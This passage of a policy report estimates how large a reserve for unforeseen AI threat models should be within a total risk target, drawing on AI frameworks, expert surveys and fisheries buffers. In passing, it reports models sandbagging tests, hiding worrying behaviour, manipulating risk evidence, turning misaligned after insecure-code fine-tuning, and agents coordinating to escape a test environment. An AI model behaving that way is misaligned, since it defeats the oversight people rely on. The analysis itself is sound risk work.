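| Risk of a missing subdomain, compared with a listed one | Reserve fraction r | K |
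|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 17% | 1.2 |
| One-quarter | 33% | 1.5 |
| Equal | 67% | 3 |
| 3 times | 86% | 7 |

People who write a framework about catastrophes presumably start with the dangers they consider worst, which favours the upper rows. But some rarely mentioned subdomains could matter a lot. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from interactions between AI agents, although such interactions could cause failures that spread from one system to another.

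As with counts of incidents, the answer also depends on how finely people divide the list. The average framework's 8 subdomains could all fall within two of the 7 domains, since two domains contain 6 subdomains each, or they could be spread over all 7. Counted by domain, the framework could therefore miss between 0% and 71% of the list. Now suppose each subdomain contains 10 specific threat models, and the framework describes 3 in each subdomain it covers. It then has 24 of 240 threat models and misses 90%. The reserve for the same framework could be as little as 0% or as much as 90%, depending on which division is used.

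No way of dividing the risks into categories is obviously right. The repository puts cyberattacks and every kind of weapon in a single subdomain, whereas OpenAI's 2023 framework had one category for cybersecurity and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same subdomains.

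A developer who reads the whole repository can add the 16 missing subdomains to its own list. Estimating what all 74 documents have missed is harder, and the repository's structure makes it nearly impossible. Slattery and colleagues revised their categories repeatedly until every relevant risk had a place. AI welfare, one of the rarest subdomains, appears in two documents. If no subdomain appears in only one document, Chao's formula gives a minimum of zero unseen kinds, but that is mostly because unusual entries were merged into broader categories.

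Comparing pairs of lists can be just as misleading, because people who write about AI risk tend to discuss the same things. More than three-quarters of the documents cover AI system safety. Suppose two average frameworks, with 8 subdomains each, have 5 in common. The capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 8 × 8 ÷ 5, or about 13. The two frameworks contain 11 different subdomains, so the formula suggests they missed about 2, when they actually missed 13 of the repository's 24.

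### What experts leave for the unforeseen

A regulator could ask experts how much risk they think comes from things nobody has thought of, instead of counting omissions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord answered a version of this question by estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, over the next 100 years. In a database of such estimates, Aird lists Ord's total as about 1 in 6. Ord gave 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he also gave 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks from human activity.

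The unforeseen risks are 20% of the total, which gives a K of 1.25. Ord also put "other" human-made risks at 1 in 50. Adding them would raise the share to 32%, but that category contains named hazards without separate estimates, such as nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets, so it doesn't belong in a reserve for unknown ones.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be 3 times too high or too low. If his other figures stayed the same, the unforeseen risk's share would be 39% if that risk were 1 in 10, and 7% if it were 1 in 90. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too narrow, since experts on such questions may be wrong by more than a factor of 10.

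A reserve for AI also needs a different ratio, because Ord's unforeseen category includes every human technology and activity. The ratio should be unforeseen AI risk divided by total AI risk, but Ord didn't say how much of the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks involves AI. If all of it does, total AI risk is 1 in 10 plus 1 in 30, and unforeseen routes account for 25% of that total. If only a quarter does, they account for about 8%.

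It is also unclear what Ord's 1 in 10 already covers. He focused on AI systems that seize control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If he meant to include every kind of AI catastrophe, the 1 in 10 may already cover some unforeseen routes, and counting them again would make the reserve too large. If he meant only power-seeking AI, known dangers such as misuse may be missing from both figures.

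Surveys provide a second way to find a residual. If people estimate both the total risk and the risk from each named cause, subtracting the named risks from the total might give the risk from everything else. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) for both. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of human extinction at 1%. The experts' medians were 20% and 6%.

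For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for biological causes and 0.05% for natural disasters other than disease. These add up to about 8% out of a total of 9.05%, which leaves a residual of 12% of the total. For extinction, the same group's estimates for the named causes add up to less than half of the total, so the residual is more than 50%.

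Part of either gap may have nothing to do with unknown hazards, because the medians for individual hazards need not add up to the median total. If three experts each assign 9% to a different listed hazard and nothing to the other two, the median for every hazard is zero, but the median total is 9%. Subtracting the sum of the hazard medians from the median total would suggest that all of the risk comes from unlisted hazards, even though each expert assigned it to a listed one.

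An older survey shows a further problem, which is that the residual depends on which known causes are counted. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. The medians for individual causes in Aird's database add up to 13.6%, which leaves a residual of 28% of the total. But participants also gave a median estimate of 4% for wars of all kinds. Using that in place of the 1% for nuclear war cuts the residual to 13%, so leaving out non-nuclear wars had more than doubled the share of risk that appeared to come from unknown causes.

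None of these residuals is specific to AI. AI appears in each survey as a single item, so a novel AI catastrophe would presumably fall under "AI" and not in the residual. Researchers could fix this quite easily by asking experts what share of AI risk they think comes from routes nobody has described. This would produce estimates of the right quantity, but they would still be guesses, and guesses from experts who had read each other's work would not be independent.

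The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, which averages about 270 in a million a year, or 27 times the illustrative limit. Their definition of catastrophe is also much stricter than a million deaths. If their forecast is roughly right, the known risk is far above the target, and the government would have to reduce it before the size of the reserve mattered much.

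### Testing early threat lists against later events

A regulator can also take an old list of threat models and see what it missed. OpenAI's 2023 framework is convenient for this because it tracked only four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Reviewers should agree on rules before they look at any events, since hindsight makes it easy to find a place on the list for almost anything. Reasonable rules would be:

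- A finding is *unlisted* if somebody who followed the 2023 text would have had no reason to test for its mechanism or build a safeguard against it.
- A finding is *underestimated* if the text covers its mechanism but the developer rated the danger too low.
- Any other finding is *anticipated*.
- Several incidents with the same mechanism count as one finding.
- Two reviewers classify each finding separately and publish their disagreements.

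One finding that counts as unlisted under these rules concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. A tester who followed OpenAI's autonomy category in 2023 would have checked whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources, but nothing in that category would have led the tester to check whether training on insecure code changed the model's behaviour on other subjects.

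The rules favour a narrower reading of the categories because a safeguard has to be designed for a mechanism, and a general fear of hostile AI would not have led anyone to inspect a set of coding exercises. Someone who reads the categories more broadly could object that a model with hostile aims is a familiar fear and that Betley and colleagues only found a new way to produce one, which would make the finding underestimated.

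The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment in August 2026 probably belong in the underestimated group, because cybersecurity and autonomy were both on the 2023 list and Anthropic was already tracking misalignment. The result also depends on whose list reviewers choose. For example, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four categories, but Anthropic's 2025 policy knowingly left it out.

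The fine-tuning discovery and the cybersecurity incidents alone give an unlisted share of 50% on the narrow reading and 0% on the broad one, so a real test needs many more findings. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two possible sources: a classification of 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and another of 135 incidents involving chatbots. Most of these incidents are presumably far less serious than the catastrophes these frameworks concern, and many would count as repeats under the fourth rule.

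Even 20 findings would leave the estimate uncertain. If reviewers judged 3 of them to be unlisted, the share would be 15%, with a 95% range from about 3% to 38%. Reviewers would also have to weight the findings by harm, since the fine-tuning discovery came from an experiment that hurt nobody and should count less than a successful attack.

Comparing the repository's own editions is a larger but cruder test. The first edition, in August 2024, had about 770 entries in 23 subdomains, and the latest has 1,725 entries in 24. The first edition therefore lacked 4% of the current subdomains and 55% of the current entries. The 55% greatly overstates the share of new dangers, because many entries describe the same risk in different words, and some additions came from older documents that the first search had missed, including a UK government paper from 2023. The 4% is probably too low, because a new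 mechanism that nobody foresaw can easily fit into an old subdomain.

Looking back over two or three years also can't reveal hazards that haven't yet appeared. The lists may be weakest for dangers that arise before release, while the company is training and testing the model, because only 13% of the repository's classified risks concern that stage, compared with 62% for the period after release.

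### Why the answers range from 4% to 90%

The last column of the table shows how much of the illustrative 10 in a million would remain for listed threat models.

| Method | r | K | Left for listed threat models (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's multipliers, without credit for good management | 80–90% | 5–10 | 1–2 |
| Average AI risk framework, equal risk per subdomain | 67% | 3 | 3.3 |
| Most thorough framework, equal risk per subdomain | 17% | 1.2 | 8.3 |
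| Ord's unforeseen risks, all human activity | 20% | 1.25 | 8 |
| Ord's unforeseen risks, if all involve AI | 25% | 1.33 | 7.5 |
| Tournament residual, catastrophe | 12% | 1.13 | 8.8 |
| Tournament residual, extinction | over 50% | over 2 | under 5 |
| Back-test of two findings | 0–50% | 1–2 | 5–10 |
| Back-test of the repository, by subdomain | 4% | 1.04 | 9.6 |

NASA's figures are the highest partly because they include known hazards that engineers had badly underestimated. Applying them to AI also means assuming that AI will surprise its developers about as often as early spacecraft surprised theirs. Ord accounted for errors in his known risks separately, through the factor of 3, so his 20% covers much less. It depends almost entirely on his own judgement of how much he had failed to imagine. Using the tournament residual means treating the gap between medians as if it were a forecast.

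The framework figures depend on the assumption that each subdomain carries equal risk, and on how finely the repository divides the subdomains. The back-tests depend on what counts as a new mechanism, and on the assumption that a few years is long enough for the important omissions to appear.

Averaging the rows would therefore make little sense, but some can be combined if they correct different errors. Suppose a developer's list omits a third of the risk, so that K is 1.5, and its estimates for both listed and omitted hazards are too low by a factor of 3. The true total is then 4.5 times the listed estimate, and the reserve has to be 78%. Also applying NASA's multiplier of 5 would count the same errors twice.

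A regulator can remove the part of the reserve that comes from incomplete lists by requiring developers to assess every relevant subdomain in the repository. The missing subdomains would then become listed hazards with their own allocations, so the 67% for an average framework would no longer apply. This would probably improve the accuracy of the total more than any choice between the rows. The reserve would only need to cover underestimated hazards and those that all 74 documents have missed. For the latter, the best available figures are still guesses like Ord's.

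## Changing the reserve when AI capabilities jump

A regulator chooses a reserve for unknown AI threat models with current AI systems in mind, but a much more capable system may arrive within months. The new system will probably be more dangerous, but the reserve fraction should rise only if unlisted risk grows faster than listed risk.

The hypothetical government accepts a yearly risk of 10 in a million. Suppose listed threat models contribute 2 in a million and unlisted ones another 2, so K, the ratio of total risk to listed risk, is 2 and the right reserve is 50%. If a new model doubles both risks, the total is 8 in a million and K is still 2. If it raises the listed risk to 3 and the unlisted risk to 9, K is 4, the reserve has to be 75%, and the total of 12 exceeds the target. Nobody can observe the unlisted risk, so people dispute which case a jump in capability resembles.

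### Reasons to raise the reserve, and reasons not to

Experience with weak models may provide little evidence about strong ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 explains that the company had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' limitations. If a model is too weak to plan a cyberattack, a year without such attacks is no evidence that the safeguards would stop a stronger model.

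A jump in capabilities can also open new routes to harm. Anthropic (2023), speculating about much stronger models, warned that it was difficult to predict what many cooperating AIs with significant resources could do. Analysts who listed hazards by studying weaker models will probably have missed some of these routes.

Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests, so the results become suspect at a dramatic leap in capability, when developers most need them. Anthropic has a related concern that, by the time models automate AI research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence.

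Many releases are only slightly more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. If every minor update restored the full reserve, the reserve would never fall, however well the models behaved.

Many safeguards carry over from one model to the next. The broad ones, such as protection against theft and monitoring of what AI agents do, are the best reason for a smaller reserve, because they also work against unlisted hazards.

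A reserve tied to a benchmark would also give developers a reason to dispute the benchmark, or to split one large step into several small ones. Regulators can prevent this splitting by comparing each new model with the one that last raised the reserve, not with its immediate predecessor. Similarly, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff compare a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small improvements add up.

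These objections are good reasons to ignore small increases in capability, but they don't justify treating a much stronger model as if it had its predecessor's record.

### A rule with a reset

A simple rule starts with K at 5, the figure from NASA's table for a programme without credit for good management. The excess over 1 then halves with each agreed period of monitored use, as it did in the Shuttle example with every 40 flights. After n periods:

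K = 1 + 4 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Periods completed | K | Reserve fraction r | Left for listed threat models (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 6.7 |

A large jump in capability sets n back to zero. If the jump comes after two periods, the reserve rises from 50% back to 80%, and the risk left for listed threat models falls from 5 to 2 in a million.

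A medium-sized step could restore part of the excess. If reviewers judge that half of the reduction so far still applies, the excess rises from 1 to 2.5, halfway back to 4. K is then 3.5, and the reserve is 71%.

Returning K to 5 assumes that the developers understand the new model at least as well as they understood the first one. NASA's table allows a K of up to 10 for technology well beyond existing knowledge, so 5 could be too low after an extreme jump.

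### What counts as a period of use

AI has no agreed unit of exposure that can be counted the way spacecraft engineers count flights. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, contrasts general-purpose AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. It also notes that nuclear risk estimates often draw on historical failure rates, whereas numerical estimates for AI often come from experts.

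If a regulator reduces the reserve after an agreed six months of use, a model that hardly anyone uses gets the same reduction as one with 100 million users. Requiring a number of conversations instead would let harmless ones fill the quota, and a million requests for recipes provide little evidence about a million hours of work by agents with access to company networks. The regulator could set a separate quota for each kind of use, such as chat, agents with internet access and AI research inside the company, and reduce the reserve only once the model has met them all. The quotas would still be arbitrary at first, because nobody knows how many hours of agent work provide as much evidence as 40 flights.

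A year without a catastrophe is also very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true yearly risk were 1 in 100, a thousand times the government's target, there would be a 99% chance of no catastrophe that year. The evidence has to come from minor incidents and near misses, which are useful only if somebody notices them.

Suppose unlisted hazards cause an average of three independent minor incidents per period. If monitors catch every incident, the chance of a period with no reports is about 5%, so such a period is good evidence that incidents are rarer than that. If monitors catch only one incident in five, the chance is about 55%, and a period with no reports is only weak evidence that incidents are rarer.

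Concealment makes this worse, because the missed incidents may be the most serious ones. Collman and colleagues report that researchers who found worrying behaviour in a model sometimes also found attempts to hide it. A regulator could stage test incidents and count a period only if monitors caught most of them, but staged incidents can only imitate hazards that somebody has already imagined.

### Early tests at fixed steps of computing power

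In 2023 and 2024, three developers linked the timing of their safety tests to "effective compute". Anthropic defined this as roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train a model if training techniques had not improved, so better techniques count as extra computing power.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. A model that passed the warning level just after one test could be at most four times beyond it at the next. That would leave a further factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, so training could continue during testing.

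Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), the company would test after any increase of more than twofold in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer of the same size. Because the buffer only matches the interval between tests, it leaves no extra room for training to continue during the tests.

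These buffers protected against overshooting a known danger level, so they were not reserves for unknown hazards. They also can't be converted into K, because nobody has shown that six times the compute means six times the risk. But they are a precedent for a margin that grows with capability. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need tests at every twofold increase or a more conservative buffer.

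OpenAI's framework came closer to a reserve. Its sample scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns", rated "low" for illustration. OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, so in principle a jump in capabilities could have raised that rating above "medium" and blocked a release. The framework did not explain how to rate a danger that no one had identified.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic now rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if "material increases in performance" could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable, and may use lighter tests to check whether they could. It may also test more often, or change its warning levels, if progress makes its buffer inadequate. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months,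 plus an extra analysis if it releases a "significantly more capable" model. It doesn't define that phrase numerically.

Judgement can account for improvements that a compute measure misses, but a fixed calendar doesn't speed up when progress does. Anthropic gives the example of progress doubling its usual rate, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. Under the old fourfold rule, the interval between tests would automatically shrink from about 7.6 months to 3.8. Under the new policy, any faster response has to come from extra analyses, and Anthropic decides when a model is capable enough to need one.

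### Possible triggers

A regulator who wants a numerical trigger could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose the best model's score rises by about 14 points a year.

On that trend, a rule that resets the reserve every 10 points would reset it about every 8.6 months. If the excess over 1 halves smoothly every six months, the reserve would fall from 80% to about 60% before each reset. With a reset every 5 points, it would fall only to about 71%. The step size therefore largely determines the size of the reserve, even if no single model makes an unusual jump. A large gain in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, can also go unnoticed in a combined score.

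METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It is easier to interpret than an index, but a test can't measure it reliably far beyond the length of its longest tasks. If those take 16 hours, the test might not distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon. A correction to METR's method can also move a model back below a trigger it had crossed. With a 10-hour trigger, for example, this would happen if a correction lowered a model's estimate by 20%, from 12 hours to 9.6.

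A test such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, has a different problem, because the score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one its developer designed. If a score of 75% triggers an increase in the reserve, the reserve would rise only if the developer's harness were used.

Scores from the standard harness are better for comparing models over time, but the higher score may be better for judging what users could do with the model, since they can build similar software around it. Google DeepMind also tries to test models with the kinds of tools and extra computing power that people are likely to use. However, a score of 95% leaves little room to measure the next jump in capabilities.

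None of these measures shows how much unlisted risk a new model adds, so none should set the size of the increase by itself. They are more useful for triggering a review, which a regulator could require if any of several measures rose sharply or a model exceeded a test's reliable range. The full reset would then apply unless the developer convinced outside reviewers that a smaller reset was enough. Developers could still dispute benchmarks, but they would gain much less by winning.

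### When the larger reserve doesn't fit

Suppose the government has reached a 50% reserve, or 5 in a million, and allocated the other 5 in a million to listed threat models. If a jump in AI capabilities then requires a reserve of 8 in a million, the government will be 3 in a million short.

It may not need to treat every model as new. Suppose older models account for 4 in a million of the listed risk and the new model would account for 1. If K is 2 for the older models and 5 for the new one, the estimated total is:

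(4 × 2) + (1 × 5) = 13 in a million

The total meets the target of 10 if the new model's listed risk falls from 1 to 0.4, even if nothing changes for the older models. The developer might achieve that with stronger safeguards or by releasing the model only to trusted users. A limited release would also provide some monitored experience with the model, although trusted users may not reveal what attackers would do. As people stop using the older models, there is more room under the target, but each unit of the new model's listed risk takes up as much room as 2.5 units from the older models.

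A developer might argue for an exception because a competitor has already released something similar. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that measuring risk against what others have released can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the accepted level of risk. If a total risk target covers all AI systems, the competitor's release is a reason for more caution because it has already used part of the total.

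If a developer can't reduce the risk enough, it has to delay the release. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic later dropped the commitment to plan for a pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development.

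The government could also openly raise the total target. If it instead kept the reserve at 50% to make room for the new model, it would be assuming that people understand that model as well as the ones they have already monitored for two periods.

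## Charging a newly found hazard to the reserve or cutting existing allocations

A newly found hazard takes up part of the total risk target whether or not anyone planned for it, so a regulator has to decide who makes room. Suppose the target is 100 units, existing sources have allocations of 60, and the reserve is 40. Inspectors then find a hazard of 15 units, created by a factory with an allocation of 20. The regulator has five basic choices:

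| Response | Existing allocations | New hazard | Reserve | Total target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on the reserve | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Cut every existing allocation by a quarter | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Cut only the factory's, from 20 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Raise the total | 60 | 15 | 40 | 115 |
| Stop the new activity until someone has assessed it | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Drawing on the reserve is quick, and nobody loses an allocation they had planned around. But the remaining 25 units cover an underestimation factor K of only 1.33, down from 1.67. The factory also has little reason to prevent the next hazard, because its own allocation isn't cut.

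A proportional cut keeps the reserve intact but makes farms and sewage works pay for the factory's mistake. It can be wasteful too, because cutting by a quarter may be cheap for one source and ruinous for another. Trading would reduce the cost. EPA's *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs* (2012), a draft memo on water pollution limits, describes how a facility with expensive controls can buy reductions from one with cheaper controls.

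Charging the factory seems fairest and gives it a strong reason to be careful, but it also discourages the factory from looking for leaks. If a company that reports a leak loses three-quarters of its allocation, and one that never checks loses nothing, fewer companies will check. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging promptly reported hazards to the reserve for a limited time and concealed ones to the source in full. An abandoned landfill may have no responsible party left to charge.

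Raising the total risk target preserves existing allocations but accepts more harm. This is reasonable if new evidence shows that the old limit was too strict. NOAA Fisheries' *Emergency Groundfish Rule Keeps Fleet Fishing* describes such a change for West Coast fish that proved more abundant than expected. Such emergency rules must respond to recent, unforeseen events or new circumstances that cause serious problems for a fishery, and the benefit of acting immediately must outweigh the value of the normal process. Discovering a new hazard, by contrast, doesn't show that people can tolerate more harm.

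Stopping gives the most protection while nobody knows how large the hazard is. However, it can be very expensive, and it works only if somebody controls the source, which rules it out for hazards such as thawing permafrost.

### Three discoveries in a row

If two more hazards of 15 units turn up and the regulator charges all three to the reserve, the reserve falls from 40 to 25, then to 10, then to −5, and the total reaches 105 units. The third hazard is no worse than the first, but it forces an immediate cut to existing allocations because the first two left only 10 units in the reserve.

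A refill rule would make the regulator cut existing allocations after each draw until the reserve is back at 40.

| Hazards found | Reserve without refilling | Existing allocations without refilling | Reserve after refilling | Existing allocations after refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | −5 | 60 | 40 | 15 |

The refill rule keeps the total within 100, but the original sources lose three-quarters of their allocations. Each cut also takes a larger share of what they have left. The first takes a quarter, the second a third and the third half, and a fourth hazard would leave them with nothing.

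The burden on the original sources is lighter if allocations for new hazards are cut too. After each discovery, the listed sources need 75 units but have only 60, so each allocation is cut by a fifth. The original sources' total then falls from 60 to 48, 38.4 and 30.7 over three discoveries. A regulator could also refill only half of each draw on the reserve, which would leave 17.5 units in reserve and 37.5 for the original sources after the third hazard. Either compromise seems easier to enforce than one that closes most of the original sources, although the reserve still shrinks with each draw if only half is refilled.

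Refilling the reserve also takes time. If a factory needs a year to install a filter and all three hazards appear within that year, their combined risk exceeds the reserve, just as it would without the rule. The regulator therefore needs a deadline for the cuts and a minimum reserve below which new activities stop.

The reserve may need refilling after a discovery, even though one fewer hazard remains unknown, because the discovery is also evidence that the list was incomplete. For the chemical plant with 12 kinds of incident seen once and 6 seen twice, Chao's formula gave a minimum of 12 unseen kinds. If the next incident is of a new kind, the plant has 13 kinds seen once, and the estimate rises to about 14.

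A long period of good monitoring without surprises is a better reason to shrink the reserve. *Tracking TMDLs* (Dolan and Killam, 2002), a field guide for campaigners, recommends a version of this for water pollution plans, which would start with a large margin of safety and gradually reduce it as estimates become more accurate. It also recommends a deadline for revising any plan that fails to meet its goals.

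### A surprise catch with no reserve to cover it

The Pacific whiting fishery off the US West Coast provides the clearest record of regulators making these choices. Boats fishing for whiting occasionally also catch darkblotched rockfish, which had been overfished. Regulators therefore gave each fleet a small allocation of rockfish and could close the fishery to a fleet that exceeded it.

In 2014 the mothership fleet, whose boats deliver their catch to processing ships at sea, had an allocation of 6.3 tonnes of darkblotched rockfish. Its boats caught 2.5 tonnes in 969 hauls and then 4.5 tonnes in the next six, according to the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2018). Some of the largest of those six hauls reached the motherships so close together that observers' reports came too late for the fleet to respond.

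The fleet's 7 tonnes were only about 2% of the year's catch limit for the whole stock, but the fleet had exceeded its own share. *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States* (National Marine Fisheries Service [NMFS], 2014) reports that the fleet voluntarily stopped fishing on October 11 and asked for another 3 tonnes. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends limits to NMFS, held an emergency meeting on October 17. The same day, NMFS transferred 3 tonnes from the catcher-processors, a fleet that processes fish on the boats that catch them. That fleet had used only 2.9 of its 9 tonnes and agreed to the transfer.

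The council also recommended giving the catcher-processors 3 tonnes from a deduction for other fisheries that catch rockfish by accident, and NMFS did so in November. NMFS expected those fisheries to catch only 15 of the 18.4 tonnes deducted for them, so it covered the surprise with allowance it did not expect them to use.

Stopping for six days was reasonable, but a permanent closure would have been costly. After reopening, the mothership fleet made 330 more hauls and caught over 14,500 tonnes of whiting and only 0.1 tonnes of additional darkblotched rockfish.

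### How the new buffer was spent

The Pacific Fishery Management Council later created a buffer for "unforeseen catch events" in 2017 and 2018, holding back 50 tonnes of darkblotched rockfish and 25 tonnes of Pacific ocean perch, another rockfish. According to the council's *Groundfish Management Team Report on Inseason Adjustments* (2017), the member who proposed the buffer expected each fleet to stay within its allocation and not rely on the extra fish.

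In June 2017, only months into the first season, the council recommended releasing the entire buffer, half to each whiting fleet. *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2017), a final rule in the Federal Register adjusting that year's fishing limits, reports the recommendation. This is the best documented case of managers drawing on such a reserve, although a release only permits extra catch and doesn't show that the fleets used it.

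Neither fleet had exceeded its allocation. By June 11 the catcher-processors had caught 26% of their darkblotched allocation, and the mothership fleet had caught 8%. But the council's technical team predicted that the catcher-processors would run short of Pacific ocean perch. At current rates, they would need 9.8 tonnes more than they had to finish catching their whiting, while the mothership fleet had slightly more than it needed.

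The predicted shortage was understandable, because the whiting quota was larger than the one analysts had used to set the rockfish allocations, and the fleets were fishing farther north to protect Chinook salmon, in waters with more perch. But managers could forecast the need, so the buffer was serving as a growth reserve rather than covering a surprise.

The release still posed little danger to the rockfish. The team expected all fisheries together to catch less than 30% of the year's limit for either species, so much of the buffer would otherwise have gone unused. It also found that catching the full limit of Pacific ocean perch would not delay that stock's recovery. The main drawback was that, as the team warned, releasing everything would leave nothing to cover another large haul later in the season.

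The team said the council could divide the buffer equally, by each fleet's share of the whiting, or by current catch rates, which would have given the mothership fleet nothing. The council could also divide it by choosing an acceptable chance that a fleet would run out. The team called the amount a policy decision because it involved fairness between fleets and tolerance for risk.

Under another option, NMFS would have automatically released enough of the buffer to cover any single haul that contained more than a chosen weight of rockfish. This would have kept the buffer available for sudden events and avoided the wait for a council meeting, but it would not have helped a fleet that exceeded its allocation through many small catches.

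Under the 2018 rule, a fleet that exceeded its rockfish share could automatically draw on the buffer, even without an unusually large haul. NMFS could close the fishery when the fleet had used both or was about to. According to the Federal Register, near real-time monitoring would allow NMFS to act before the catch reached other fisheries' shares. The rule gives quick access to the buffer, but it gives a fleet less reason to avoid small overruns than a rule that covers only sudden large ones.

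### Making sources earn access

The same fishery has a stricter reserve for Chinook salmon, some populations of which are protected under the Endangered Species Act. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2021) allows whiting boats an accidental catch of 11,000 Chinook a year and other groundfish boats 5,500. A shared reserve of 3,500 brings the total to 20,000, so the reserve fraction is 17.5%.

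A group of boats can use the reserve only if measures to reduce its salmon catch were in place before its sector reached its limit. For example, NMFS might have closed an area to those boats or approved a salmon protection plan agreed on by at least three whiting boats. Without such measures, fishing stops at the ordinary limit.

This condition deals with the weak incentive created by a free reserve, because boats have to take precautions before they know whether they will need the reserve. But it doesn't make the sharing fair, because either sector can use all 3,500 fish, and the other must then stop at its own limit. A sector surprised late therefore gets less protection than one surprised early, even if it took every precaution.

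The reserve is for years when the accidental catch "increases unexpectedly" (National Marine Fisheries Service, *Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery Management Plan Salmon Biological Opinion*, 2022). Nobody needed it in 2021, when both sectors caught only about a fifth of their ordinary limits, according to the agency's *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Reserve* (2022).

Both fishing reserves cover unusual amounts of a harm that managers already understand. They are good evidence of how people spend a reserve, but they don't show that a reserve of this size would cover a hazard missing from the list.

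### When the easiest choice is to use the reserve

In water pollution, administrative procedure can influence the choice. Under the 2012 draft memo, a state could use a TMDL's reserve capacity without formally revising the TMDL, though EPA recommended 30 days' notice. Changing the margin of safety, or moving part of the load between permitted sources and sources such as farms, would generally need a revision, with public comment and federal approval.

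Suppose inspectors find a forgotten landfill and classify it with the farms. If the state wants to cut the factories' allocations to offset the landfill, it has to reopen the TMDL. The change is much easier if the landfill fits within the farms' combined allocation or the TMDL has enough reserve capacity. A state with limited staff will probably prefer the easier route even if the factories could reduce pollution more cheaply.

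According to a footnote in the memo, reserve capacity may be particularly relevant when some sources of a pollutant are unknown. The footnote's example is PCBs, a group of persistent toxic chemicals.

EPA's guidance on what to do if the water stays polluted also varied. In 1991 EPA said a state must revise a TMDL if monitoring showed the water did not or would not meet its standards. The 2012 draft said only that states "may wish" to change it. By then there were more than 46,000 TMDLs, and the draft suggested that writing new ones and carrying out existing ones would generally do more good than revising old ones. This may be a sensible use of staff, but it can leave a newly found source outside the budget for years.

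Some regulators have no stated reserve for newly found hazards. Recent downward revisions of the carbon budget did not determine which countries or industries should emit less. Under the NRC's new rules, a newly identified possible accident may leave a reactor's estimated risk above the agreed level while the plant responds.

### AI agents that work together to escape a test

AI developers face the same choice when they discover a danger in testing that their risk estimates missed. Suppose a developer runs 100 AI agents in an isolated test environment. Escaping takes two steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of discovering each step. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering both, so the chance that at least one of the 100 escapes is about 1%.

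Suppose the agents can share what they learn. The chance that at least one discovers a given step is about 63%, so the chance that the group discovers both is about 40%. Coordination has made an escape 40 times as likely without making any individual agent more capable.

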